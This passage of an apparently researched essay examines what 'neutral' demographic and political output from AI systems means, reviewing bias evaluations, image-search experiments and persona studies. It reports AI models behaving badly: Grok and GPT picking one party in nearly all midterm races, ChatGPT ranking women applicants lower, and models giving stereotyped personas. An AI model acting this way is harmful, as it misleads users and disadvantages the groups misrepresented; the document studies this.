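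The argument shows that every target needs a reason, including the target of leaving the output alone, so "we changed nothing" is not a sufficient defense. It does not show that the company should change the number. The company can still defend workforce shares as accurate if its output really matches the workforce, just as a map can show a border without taking sides in the war that produced it. The argument does not support equal shares either, since they are also somebody's choice.

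### Bernstein's reply

Bernstein rejects Sunstein's history, arguing that the Court did not regard the common law as part of nature and was not trying to protect a supposedly natural distribution of wealth from redistribution. He also denies that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it realised it had mistaken government inaction for a neutral baseline. Some historians think the judges of the period cared about a different kind of neutrality and objected to laws that favoured one class over another. Sunstein has since conceded that his article was not legal history, though he still sees a close connection between the Court's view of what states could regulate and its use of common-law baselines.

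Bernstein's three points concern what certain judges believed and why the Court changed course. They matter in constitutional law, where, by his count in 2003, four sitting justices had accepted Sunstein's reading. If Bernstein is right, lawyers cannot cite *Lochner* as the case from which the Court learned this lesson. But the three premises apply to anyone who infers that a result is neutral because nobody interfered with it, whether or not the judges of 1905 reasoned that way.

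### Defaults that nobody states

Another way to aim for neutrality is to leave out which group a person belongs to. For example, a chatbot could tell a story about a developer without using "he" or "she". Whether this is neutral depends on what readers assume about the developer's gender.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for such an assumption in the way people write. They used word vectors computed from more than 630 billion words on nearly 3 billion web pages, mostly in English. They measured how similar the vectors of 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", were to those of 38 words for women and 36 for men.

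The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The difference was 0.465 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. An earlier study of how strongly science is associated with men and the arts with women found a difference of 1.24. English speakers sometimes use "man" and "he" for people in general, which alone could have produced the result, but Bailey and colleagues found a similar difference when they left those words out.

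They also tested words for personality traits. If writers treat men as the default person, words for men should be close to traits of every kind, while words for women should be close mainly to stereotypically feminine traits. The 538 trait words were again closer overall to words for men, by 0.286 standard deviations. Words for men were about equally close to stereotypically masculine and feminine traits, whereas words for women were closer to the feminine ones. This last difference was only just statistically significant, both here and with a second list of 178 traits, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

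Word vectors describe how millions of writers use words, so they cannot show what a particular reader pictures. Bailey and colleagues cite smaller psychological studies of what people picture. When asked to think of an example of a person, participants described more men than women. Readers of the story may therefore picture a man, especially since most developers are men. If the story were about a nurse, they would probably picture a woman.

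Readers of a story without pronouns therefore infer the characters' genders from their own assumptions, much as a generator does with an underspecified prompt. Mentioning gender only for women does not solve the problem, because "a developer" and "a female developer" together present the woman as the exception. Mentioning everyone's gender brings back the question of what share of the characters each gender should have, while mentioning nobody's leaves the reader's default in place.

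### What political balance is measured against

For political content, the shares are mostly of arguments and opinions. Researchers compare a model's answers with several references, which correspond roughly to the targets for pictures of people. They test for symmetry with mirrored prompts, which make the same request from opposing sides, much like swapping the name on a CV. They use surveys of public opinion to check whether the answers match a population's views, and the evidence to check whether they are accurate. The answer that counts as correct can differ depending on the reference used.

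| Reference | "Is climate change caused by human activity?" | "Should abortion be legal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored prompts | Equally good essays for yes and for no | Equally good essays for yes and for no |
| Public opinion | Yes and no in the proportions found in a survey | Yes and no in the proportions found in a survey |
| Evidence | Yes | No answer from evidence alone |

Evaluators can use mirrored prompts without knowing the right answer, but they must decide what the opposing sides are, and the test assumes that both deserve equally good support. On climate change, a model can meet that requirement only by making the case against human causes look stronger than it is or the case for them look weaker. The evidence is clearly a better reference there, but it helps little with abortion, because people who agree on all the medical facts still disagree about what the law should be.

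Using public opinion as a baseline requires choosing which public, and it is also hard to compare a model's answers with those of any public. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a large US census survey. The models, none later than 2024, tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different answer orders to remove this effect, each option became about equally likely.

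A model that answers survey questions at random can appear to share a group's political views. Suppose one group splits 55–45 on a question and another splits 80–20. Random answers split 50–50, at a distance of 0.10 from the first group and 0.60 from the second, so a researcher might conclude that the model shares the first group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in earlier comparisons with opinion surveys, models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly divided.

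Another approach is to ask people whether an answer is fair. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Perceptions are a reasonable guide to trust, but people who lean strongly one way may see a balanced answer as biased the other way.

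Stray's definition partly addresses this by measuring each side's approval separately. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should approve of the answer, and the percentage who approve should be the same on both sides. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, as long as it fairly includes their perspective. Suppose one answer satisfies 80% of the left and 60% of the right, another satisfies 70% of each, and a third satisfies 30% of each. The rule selects the second. But if the second were not available, a strict reading would select the third over the first, even though fewer people on both sides approve of it. Requiring equal acceptance rates can cause the same levelling down. A side could also gain influence over the answer by refusing to approve anything that gives its opponents a fair hearing.

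### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for instance, the charged liberal question assumes that border policy is racist, and the charged conservative one assumes that the country is being invaded. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

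- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than others without being asked to
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models scored 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mainly in response to charged questions, and charged liberal questions distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI checked the grader with reference answers it had prepared to illustrate the objectivity it wants, and even these did not score zero.

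OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 response in 1,000 were political, almost a tenth of those could show bias without contradicting the estimate.

In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly measures how the model behaves in conversation. The five faults amount to a working definition, but Edwards has a point, because a model could avoid opinions and charged language and still be wrong about which views deserve a hearing. OpenAI requires balance only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the result depends on who decides which viewpoints are legitimate.

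Anthropic tests for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. A grader model checks whether the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately records whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without added instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from more equal treatment of requests for funny political stories and for persuasion.

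The grader affects the result. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes accepting a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders were applying different ideas of neutrality, since a model that writes one party's essay and politely avoids writing the other's is treating the parties differently even if it offends neither.

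Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures could give quite different results. Its test mainly covers American politics, weights every topic equally and evaluates single answers rather than whole conversations. A perfect score would mean that a model treats the two sides of each pair alike, but would not show how it treats socialists, libertarians or anyone else whose position is not one of the two.

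Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a study by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Neither model's picks followed local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

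OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The question also did not let the model decline to choose, which would have been the most obviously neutral response. Still, some voters will ask this way. OpenAI's own test leaves out web search, so it would not detect the problem if it came from the sources a model finds. In Convovo's study, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

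### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. They say neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political views reject. They also argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that inaction favours the stronger side. They add that nobody can verify that a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its designers' intentions are hidden.

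The last point shows only that neutrality is hard to confirm. The first point is stronger, but it rules out only neutrality between all possible views. A company might just want to avoid favouring either of two parties that both accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this limited neutrality may be possible. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

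| Approximation | What happens | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users miss useful information |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | The facts may imply a position |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still persuade |
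| Uniform neutrality | It answers consistently across users and comparable topics | It ignores users' circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own views | It may entrench them |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems that lean different ways | Users get contradictory answers |

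Their example of avoidance shows how Sunstein's problem can arise in a single sentence. A user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current figure is 30%. The reply is true and contains no opinion, but the user may take it as support for 30%.

Some of the approximations are incompatible. Fisher and colleagues classify mirroring the user's politics as reflective neutrality, but OpenAI counts amplifying the user's stance as bias. Neutrality through diversity allows results most people would find troubling. If equal numbers of voters had asked Grok and GPT about the midterms, the two parties would have received roughly equal numbers of recommendations, but hardly anyone would have received balanced advice.

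Calling these methods approximations also assumes that someone can tell which answers are closer to neutral. If there is no neutral point, someone has to choose a baseline first. Fisher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the methods on other qualities, such as usefulness, safety and respect for the user's choices. In their own test of models, they also decided where neutrality was unnecessary. They expected direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short by presenting several viewpoints on 69% of them. Expecting a model to simply oppose slavery is a judgement about which disputes deserve neutrality, even if many people would agree with it.

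### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also set the baseline. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for language models bought by federal agencies. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

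In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models, obtain documents from vendors about how the models work and how people may use them, and give users a way to report output that violates the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The pressure may have had effects beyond procurement. Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic was highlighting its political neutrality as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

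Supporters of the order can argue that agencies serve citizens of every party and should not pay for deliberately slanted tools. A buyer may specify what it wants, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. Regulating intent also makes sense, because developers have more control over what they deliberately add to a model than over everything it learned from its data. The historical errors of Google's Gemini, which the order cites without naming the product, show that deliberate tuning can make a system less accurate. The order also allows disclosed judgements, so a vendor can comply by being open about its choices.

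Critics can answer that an order against ideological dogma is not neutral if the only dogma it names belongs to one side. Vendors who want government contracts may avoid whatever the current administration dislikes, and a later administration could use the same wording against different views. The focus on intention also makes the untuned model the baseline. Suppose women make up 5% of the developers in a chatbot's stories because of patterns in its training data. The neutrality principle seems to allow this, but a vendor who deliberately raised the share to 40% might have to disclose or undo the change. The truth-seeking principle could count against the 5% figure only if the user had asked for a factual account of who works in computing.

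## What the shares do to the people who see them

Supporters of workforce shares predict that showing fifty women among the hundred developers would mislead viewers, and supporters of higher shares predict that showing twenty would discourage girls from entering the field. Experiments can test these predictions, but both sides can often cite the same result as support. If people who see more women raise their estimates of women's share of the profession, supporters of workforce shares can say the estimates have become less accurate, while supporters of higher shares can say computing has begun to look more open to women.

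### Estimates of who does a job

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) tested how far search results change these estimates. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but do not report how many took part. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations and answered three other questions that disguised the study's purpose. Two weeks later, the researchers showed them a page of image search results for the same occupation with a chosen share of women, then asked the questions again.

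On average, the answers followed this formula, with every share written as a number between 0 and 1:

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.070 × share shown + 0.803 × first estimate

Kay and colleagues summarise the effect as a shift of about 7%. This is easy to misread, because the estimate rises by 7 percentage points only if the pictures go from no women to only women. The targets for developers differ by much less than that. The table applies the formula to someone whose first estimate was the correct figure, 20%.

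| Women in the pictures | Predicted later estimate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23.8% |
| 20% | 24.9% |
| 40% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 27.0% |

Equal shares raise the estimate by only about 2 points compared with workforce shares. The estimate goes up by about 5 points even when the pictures show the same 20% that the person had guessed, because people whose first answer was low tended to give a higher one later, whatever they saw. People's earlier beliefs had by far the greatest influence on their later estimates. Those beliefs were fairly accurate, since the official shares accounted for about 72% of the variation in the first estimates.

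A single page of results therefore gives little support to either prediction. Advocates of equal shares can argue that the pictures mislead people by only about 2 points, but they must then accept that the pictures make computing look more open by only that amount.

Pictures of politicians had a larger effect. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) reports an experiment in which 304 Americans and 303 Britons spent at least 20 seconds looking at a mock page of Google results for their own lower house of parliament. The page showed either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. Those who saw the skewed page then underestimated women's real share by 10.9 points on average, while those who saw the balanced page had an average error of 0.09 points. The difference between the groups was nearly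 one standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.93), which is large for such a short exposure.

In a second experiment, 781 Americans gave an estimate only after seeing the page. The skewed page lowered their estimates of women's share by 11.5 points, and a page with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of that group's share by 10.6 points.

An inaccurate page did not always leave people with inaccurate beliefs. Women held 29% of the seats in the US House of Representatives, so for the American participants the balanced page overstated women's share by 21 points and the skewed page understated it by 19, yet only the skewed page left people far wrong on average. Perhaps participants knew that women do not hold half the seats and discounted what they saw, but had less reason to doubt a page full of men. The average hides individual mistakes, since estimates in the balanced group had a standard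 deviation of about 11 points.

### Hiring, elections and belonging

A wrong estimate matters more if people act on it. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) studied hiring. They chose four jobs that most Americans know nothing about (chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary) so that participants would have few expectations. Each of 130 participants saw search results for all four jobs, and each job was randomly assigned a page showing either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each.

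Before seeing the pages, participants mostly guessed that someone in these jobs would be a man. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more likely worker in 58% of answers if the page was balanced and 31% if it was skewed. They then saw pictures of two applicants, a man and a woman, and hired one. Judging by the reported test statistics, they chose the woman about 64% of the time after balanced results and about 39% after skewed ones. In another experiment, with 128 people, one page showed seven women for every three men and the other again showed nine men for every woman. The gap in how often participants chose the woman grew to about 33 percentage points.

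These results support the claim that skewed pictures can lead to discrimination, but they do not show that pictures should match real proportions. If nine in ten perukers really were men, an accurate page would presumably have had the same effect, and an employer would still have no good reason to prefer the male applicant. Someone who wants pictures to discourage discrimination therefore has a reason to show a larger share of women than the workforce has. Equal shares did not lead to equal treatment either, since participants who saw a balanced page favoured the woman.

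The less people know about a subject, the more the pictures seem to affect them. The experiments by Kay, Rohrbach, Vlasceanu and their co-authors can all be used to estimate the effect of raising women's share of the pictures from 10% to 50%. The first row of the table uses the formula for familiar occupations.

| What people judged | What they knew beforehand | Effect of showing 50% women instead of 10% |
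|---|---|---|
| Women's share of a familiar occupation | A good deal | Estimate rises by about 3 points |
| Women's share of a parliament | Something | Estimate rises by about 11 points |
| Whom to hire for an unfamiliar job | Almost nothing | People choose the woman about 25 points more often |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because a hiring choice is not an estimate and the procedures differed. People asked about women straight after seeing pictures of women and men may also guess what the researchers are looking for. Kay and colleagues reduced this risk with their distracting questions and the two-week gap, which might partly explain why they found the smallest effect. For a well-known job such as software developer, their result is probably the best guide.

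In the parliamentary experiments, the pictures influenced judgements about elections much less than estimates of who sits in parliament. In the first experiment, Rohrbach and colleagues asked participants how electable women are compared with men, on a scale from −5 to 5. They calculated that the skewed page, by lowering estimates of women's share of parliament, reduced this rating by 0.17 and reduced people's sense that government listens to them by 0.19 on a five-point scale.

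Both effects are small and depend on a statistical assumption, because the researchers assigned the pictures at random but not the beliefs. People who think few women sit in parliament may rate women as less electable for some other reason. In the second experiment, the effect on whether people felt heard did not extend to Republicans.

None of this tests whether pictures put people off a career. Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) come closer in *An Image of Society*. They varied the proportions of women and people of colour in search results for occupations, then asked viewers for their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. Both proportions affected the answers, as did the viewer's own gender and race.

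This finding supports the concern about discouragement more directly than a change in estimates does. It also means an average over all viewers can be misleading, since the same pictures could make women feel more at home while leaving men indifferent. But people can feel they would belong in a field and still choose another one. The finding is also not evidence for equal shares over a guaranteed minimum.

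### Pictures, words and age

A company could avoid the question of shares by describing people in words, which can leave gender out. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of pictures and text on a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 completed the task. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and another looked them up on Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants uploaded a description of each thing they looked up. After each upload, they rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

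On average, these ratings were 0.06 further from zero, in either direction, in the image group than in either of the other groups. If the scale measured shares, this would be 3 percentage points further from an even split. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

Reading text had almost the same effect as looking up apples. Leaving gender out therefore seems to neither strengthen nor weaken stereotypes, which fits the view that readers fill the gap with their own assumptions. The experiment cannot show which shares are best, because participants found their own pictures and nobody varied the proportion of women.

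The study by Guilbeault and colleagues offers some evidence about how long such effects last. Participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they paired words for men with science and words for women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group immediately after the search task and three days later. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. They measured explicit ratings only during the search task. The experiments on parliaments and unfamiliar jobs also measured their effects immediately, so we know little about how long a changed estimate lasts.

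The effects of many small exposures could add up. According to cultivation theory, which originated in television research, heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Kay and colleagues cite the theory as a reason to take a small immediate effect seriously. The effects could also level off or fade between viewings, and experiments with a single exposure cannot distinguish these possibilities.

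Images can also show the right shares of women and men but mislead about their ages. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women consistently looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. On the film database IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In a nationally representative experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with youth and affected whom they preferred to hire.

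Of these studies, this one gives the clearest support for accuracy as a target, because hardly anyone would defend the age gap as an ideal. Matching the workforce and treating women and men alike both require removing the gap, whereas the two aims conflict over the share of women among developers.

Language models show the same pattern. Science News reports in *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* that when ChatGPT wrote CVs for people with typically female and male names, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. It then ranked the female applicants as less qualified.

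### What viewers rate as good results

Kay and colleagues also asked what people want from an image search. For each occupation, they made pages of eight pictures with up to seven mixes of women and men. These included only men, only women, equal numbers, Google's own proportions and the proportions in US labour statistics. Participants chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search term.

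Participants tended to choose pictures of whichever gender was more common in the occupation, and to rate pages higher when they showed more of that gender. They did not prefer women or men in general. For an occupation that is half women, their ratings of a page of only men and a page of only women did not differ significantly.

For an occupation that is 20% women, raising women's share of the pictures from 20% to 50% would reduce the odds of a better rating by about a third, according to a rough estimate from the published coefficients. A company that trains its generator on user ratings could therefore unintentionally push it away from equal shares.

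The quality of the available pictures may have contributed. Raters tended to find people of the less common gender in Google's results less professional-looking and more inappropriate. Kay and colleagues call this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the sexualised pictures from a search for female construction workers. They adjusted for the ratings of the picture each participant chose, but not for the ratings of all the pictures on the page. An image generator does not depend on what is already online, so it could avoid some of this by producing better pictures of women in male-dominated jobs.

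They then consider three policies for a search engine:

- **The stereotype model** exaggerates the existing imbalance or leaves the exaggeration in place. It might improve ratings, but over time it could make people's beliefs less accurate and limit their career ambitions.
- **The reality model** matches labour statistics. It should hardly affect ratings, because Google's results were already close to the real shares, and it might make beliefs more accurate.
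- **The balanced model** shows equal or nearly equal numbers. It would probably lower ratings at first, but could eventually lead people to associate occupations less strongly with one gender.

Kay and colleagues do not recommend any of the three. For the balanced model, they suggest that ratings might recover as people come to believe that the real proportions are more equal. Unless the workforce changed too, that belief would be false. An advocate of accuracy would see the false belief as a drawback, while an advocate of equal shares might accept it if it led more women to enter the occupation.

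The reality model would have required only small changes to Google's results. In 2013, an occupation that was half women had about 45% women in its image results. Metaxa and colleagues later put the figure at 42% and found little improvement since 2013. They also found that an occupation that was 22% people of colour had 16% in its results.

People can rate stereotypical results highly without thinking the stereotypes are right. Participants were judging how well pictures matched a search term, and someone who regrets that most carpenters are men may still find a man the more recognisable example. In interviews and focus groups that Smith and colleagues review, people recognised stereotypes in generated images and described them as disparaging or socially harmful. Someone who objects to a stereotype could want 20%, 40% or 50% women, so these complaints do not establish a preferred target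 either.

*Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender bias in search results. User complaints are therefore a poor measure of how far a system is from any target.

### From search results to generated pictures

The experiments on shares all used image search results, and their findings may not apply to image generators. A search page shows many people at once, so viewers can see roughly what share are women. Someone who asks a generator for one picture of a developer sees only one person. People can see the share only if they make many requests or come across many generated pictures in adverts and articles. Viewers who know that a picture is artificial may also treat it as weaker evidence about the world.

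Experiments with AI-generated people have begun to appear. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) includes a hiring experiment with 570 participants. It studies physical attractiveness, which a company's pictures could distort even if they met every target for gender and race.

A ratio of nine men to every woman may seem too extreme to represent what generators produce. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures of people in 67 occupations when the prompt did not specify a gender. Google's results for parliaments were also much less skewed than the experimental page. Across 56 countries, Rohrbach and colleagues found that women made up an average of 29.2% of the people in search results for lower or single chambers, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide.

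But averages over many occupations include jobs in which most of the pictures show women, so a single job can be more skewed towards men than the average. Raza and colleagues' 20 pictures of software engineers included no women. The nine-to-one experiments are a reasonable guide to the worst cases, but would exaggerate the effect of a generator only slightly off its target. The experiments also provide the strongest case for removing stereotype exaggeration.

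### Comparing the targets directly

None of these experiments directly compared the effects of equal, population-matched and corrective shares on beliefs or ambitions. Kay and colleagues made pages with equal shares and with workforce shares, but they analysed beliefs by the percentage of women shown and had no corrective target. Rohrbach and colleagues compared equal shares with extreme under-representation, but did not test the real share of 29%, which lies between them. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose jobs so that participants would not know the real shares, so their experiment could not test whether matching those shares improves people's beliefs.

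A direct comparison would need many participants if the effects are as small as they were for familiar occupations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a study needs about

n = 16σ²/d²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Suppose σ is 11 points, as in the group that saw the balanced page of politicians. The formula for familiar occupations predicts that pictures with 50% women will raise estimates by 2.1 points compared with pictures with 20%. Detecting this would take about 440 people per group. The predicted difference between 40% and 50% women is only 0.7 points, which would take nearly 4,000 people per group.

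Such a study would still measure only beliefs after one viewing. To test whether pictures discourage girls from computing, researchers would have to show groups of children pictures with different shares of women over several years and record which subjects they chose. They would also have to separate the effect of the pictures from that of parents, teachers and the developers the children meet.

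## Whether reaching the target removes the bias

A chatbot could give women half of the parts in its stories about work by making every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man. This would meet a target of equal shares even though every story followed a stereotype. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) describes a milder case. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote 360 stories about people in nine occupations, and 172 of the protagonists (48%) were women, but the imbalance was much larger in manual jobs and several technical ones.

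Setting a target for each occupation would catch this. But a generator could still meet a corrective target of, say, 40 women among a hundred developers and show every woman taking notes while the men write code.

### Shift and exaggeration

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden and colleagues asked four language models for over 1.5 million personas, which are short profiles of invented workers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each request named one of 41 US occupations but gave no details about the person. The model filled in a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a biography.

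Van der Linden and colleagues compared the results with US labour statistics and looked for two kinds of distortion. A shift moves a group's share in the same direction in every occupation. Stereotype exaggeration makes each occupation more lopsided than it already is. The table shows both in three imaginary occupations.

| Women in the workforce | With a shift | With exaggeration | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
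| 20% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 85% | 95% | 100% |

Exaggeration leaves women's average share at 50%, so anyone who checks only the average will miss it. The two distortions also need different repairs. Telling the system to show fewer women would help with the shift, but it would worsen the exaggeration in the first occupation and reduce it in the last.

To separate the two, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve of this form for each group:

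ln(m/(1 − m)) = α + β(b − b₀)

Here b is the group's real share of an occupation, m is its share of the personas, and b₀ is its real share in the median occupation. The intercept α gives the shift at the median occupation, and the slope β measures how quickly the personas' share rises with the real one. For women, b₀ is about 36% and α is −0.85 with all four models pooled, so m is about 30%, 6 points below the real share. The slope is slightly steeper than it would be if the personas matched the workforce, which indicates mild exaggeration.

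On a simple average across occupations, however, the models showed slightly too many women. Both results can be true because the average describes the whole set of personas, while the intercept describes a typical occupation. Suppose women's real shares of five occupations are 10%, 20%, 36%, 60% and 90%, and a model shows 2%, 85%, 30%, 70% and 98%. The model overstates women's share by almost 14 points on average, nearly all of it from the second occupation, yet it shows too few women in the middle one. The researchers also used a version of the regression that gives less weight to outlying occupations.

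The pooled fit puts women 6 points below their real share, but the sign of that intercept is doubtful. When each model is fitted separately, the curves put women 7 to 11 points above their real share in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, and 7.6 points below it in Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled result.

The distortions were larger for race. Averaged over occupations and models, White workers' share was 31 percentage points too low and Black workers' share 9 points too low, while Hispanic workers' share was 17 points too high and Asian workers' share 12 points too high. Part of the White shortfall probably arises because the official figures also count many Hispanic workers as White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their personas more than one label.

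Overlapping categories do not explain the result for Black workers. They make up about 11% of the median occupation, but only 0.3% of its personas according to the fitted curve. The slope for Black workers was also unusually flat because the models showed hardly any Black workers outside a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver, although a flat slope would normally count as a reduction in stereotypes.

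### Always choosing the likelier gender

A model that shows the wrong share of women may be varying its answers in the wrong proportions, or it may be giving practically the same answer every time. Van der Linden and colleagues call the first kind of output distributional and the second modal. They distinguished the two by calculating the percentage of each occupation's personas that belonged to the most common gender or race. The table gives the median across the 41 occupations.

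| Model | Most common gender (%) | Most common race (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral-medium | 100 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89 | 62 |

For gender, all four models were mostly modal. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. Gemini's personas were about as racially varied as the real workforce, but not in every job. It made 96% of cooks and 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, while roughly half of real housekeepers are.

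The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender as it has in reality, but they reversed it in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation. In 20 of those 27, the model made most workers women in a job that men dominate. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, which is 65 percentage points above their share of the workforce and 35 above an equal split. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of American chefs.

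A system can produce modal output even if its estimates of the workforce are accurate. Suppose it correctly estimates that 80% of developers are men. If it turns that probability into a single answer by picking the more likely gender each time, it will make the error of showing men in all of a hundred pictures.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied this step in American voter files. Many states do not record voters' race, so companies estimate the probability of each race from details such as name and location. One major vendor then records only the most likely race. In North Carolina, where voters can state their own race, the share this vendor recorded as Black was 28.2% lower than the share who identified as Black. Faulty probabilities accounted for 16.3 of those points, and recording only the most likely race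 accounted for the other 11.9.

Dong and colleagues prove that this second error can arise even when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the people given an 80% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. The error inflates the count of whichever group is largest locally. In Hawaii, for example, the vendor's file counts too many Asian voters.

Drawing each label at random, in proportion to the probabilities, makes the totals right on average. For real voters, it also makes individual guesses less accurate. With an 80–20 split, always guessing the larger group is right 80% of the time, while random draws are right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Dong and colleagues largely avoid this loss by choosing all the labels together, so that the totals match and as few individual guesses as possible change. An invented developer has no true gender, so an image generator could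 use random draws without losing this kind of accuracy.

Language models already choose their words partly at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much. If a model gives men a probability p, it will choose a man with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With p at 80%, this gives 80% men at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.2. The formula is a simplification, since a persona's gender usually emerges over several words. Van der Linden and colleagues used each model's default temperature. If the defaults were near 1, the models' probabilities must already have been close to 0% or 100%, so "picking the likelier gender" describes what the models produced better than how they produced it. One possible cause of such extreme probabilities is mode collapse, in which later training narrows the range of a model's answers. *Reflections and New Directions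 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) links mode collapse to one-dimensional portrayals of groups.

Settings also affect bias in image generators. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing only the number of steps a generator takes to form a picture could reduce or amplify the bias. Midjourney's pictures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* look much like modal output. Given just a job title, it drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations, including nurse and dental hygienist, and women are the majority in most of those 11. But there is only one picture per job title, so we can't tell whether Midjourney would draw a woman for the same job again.

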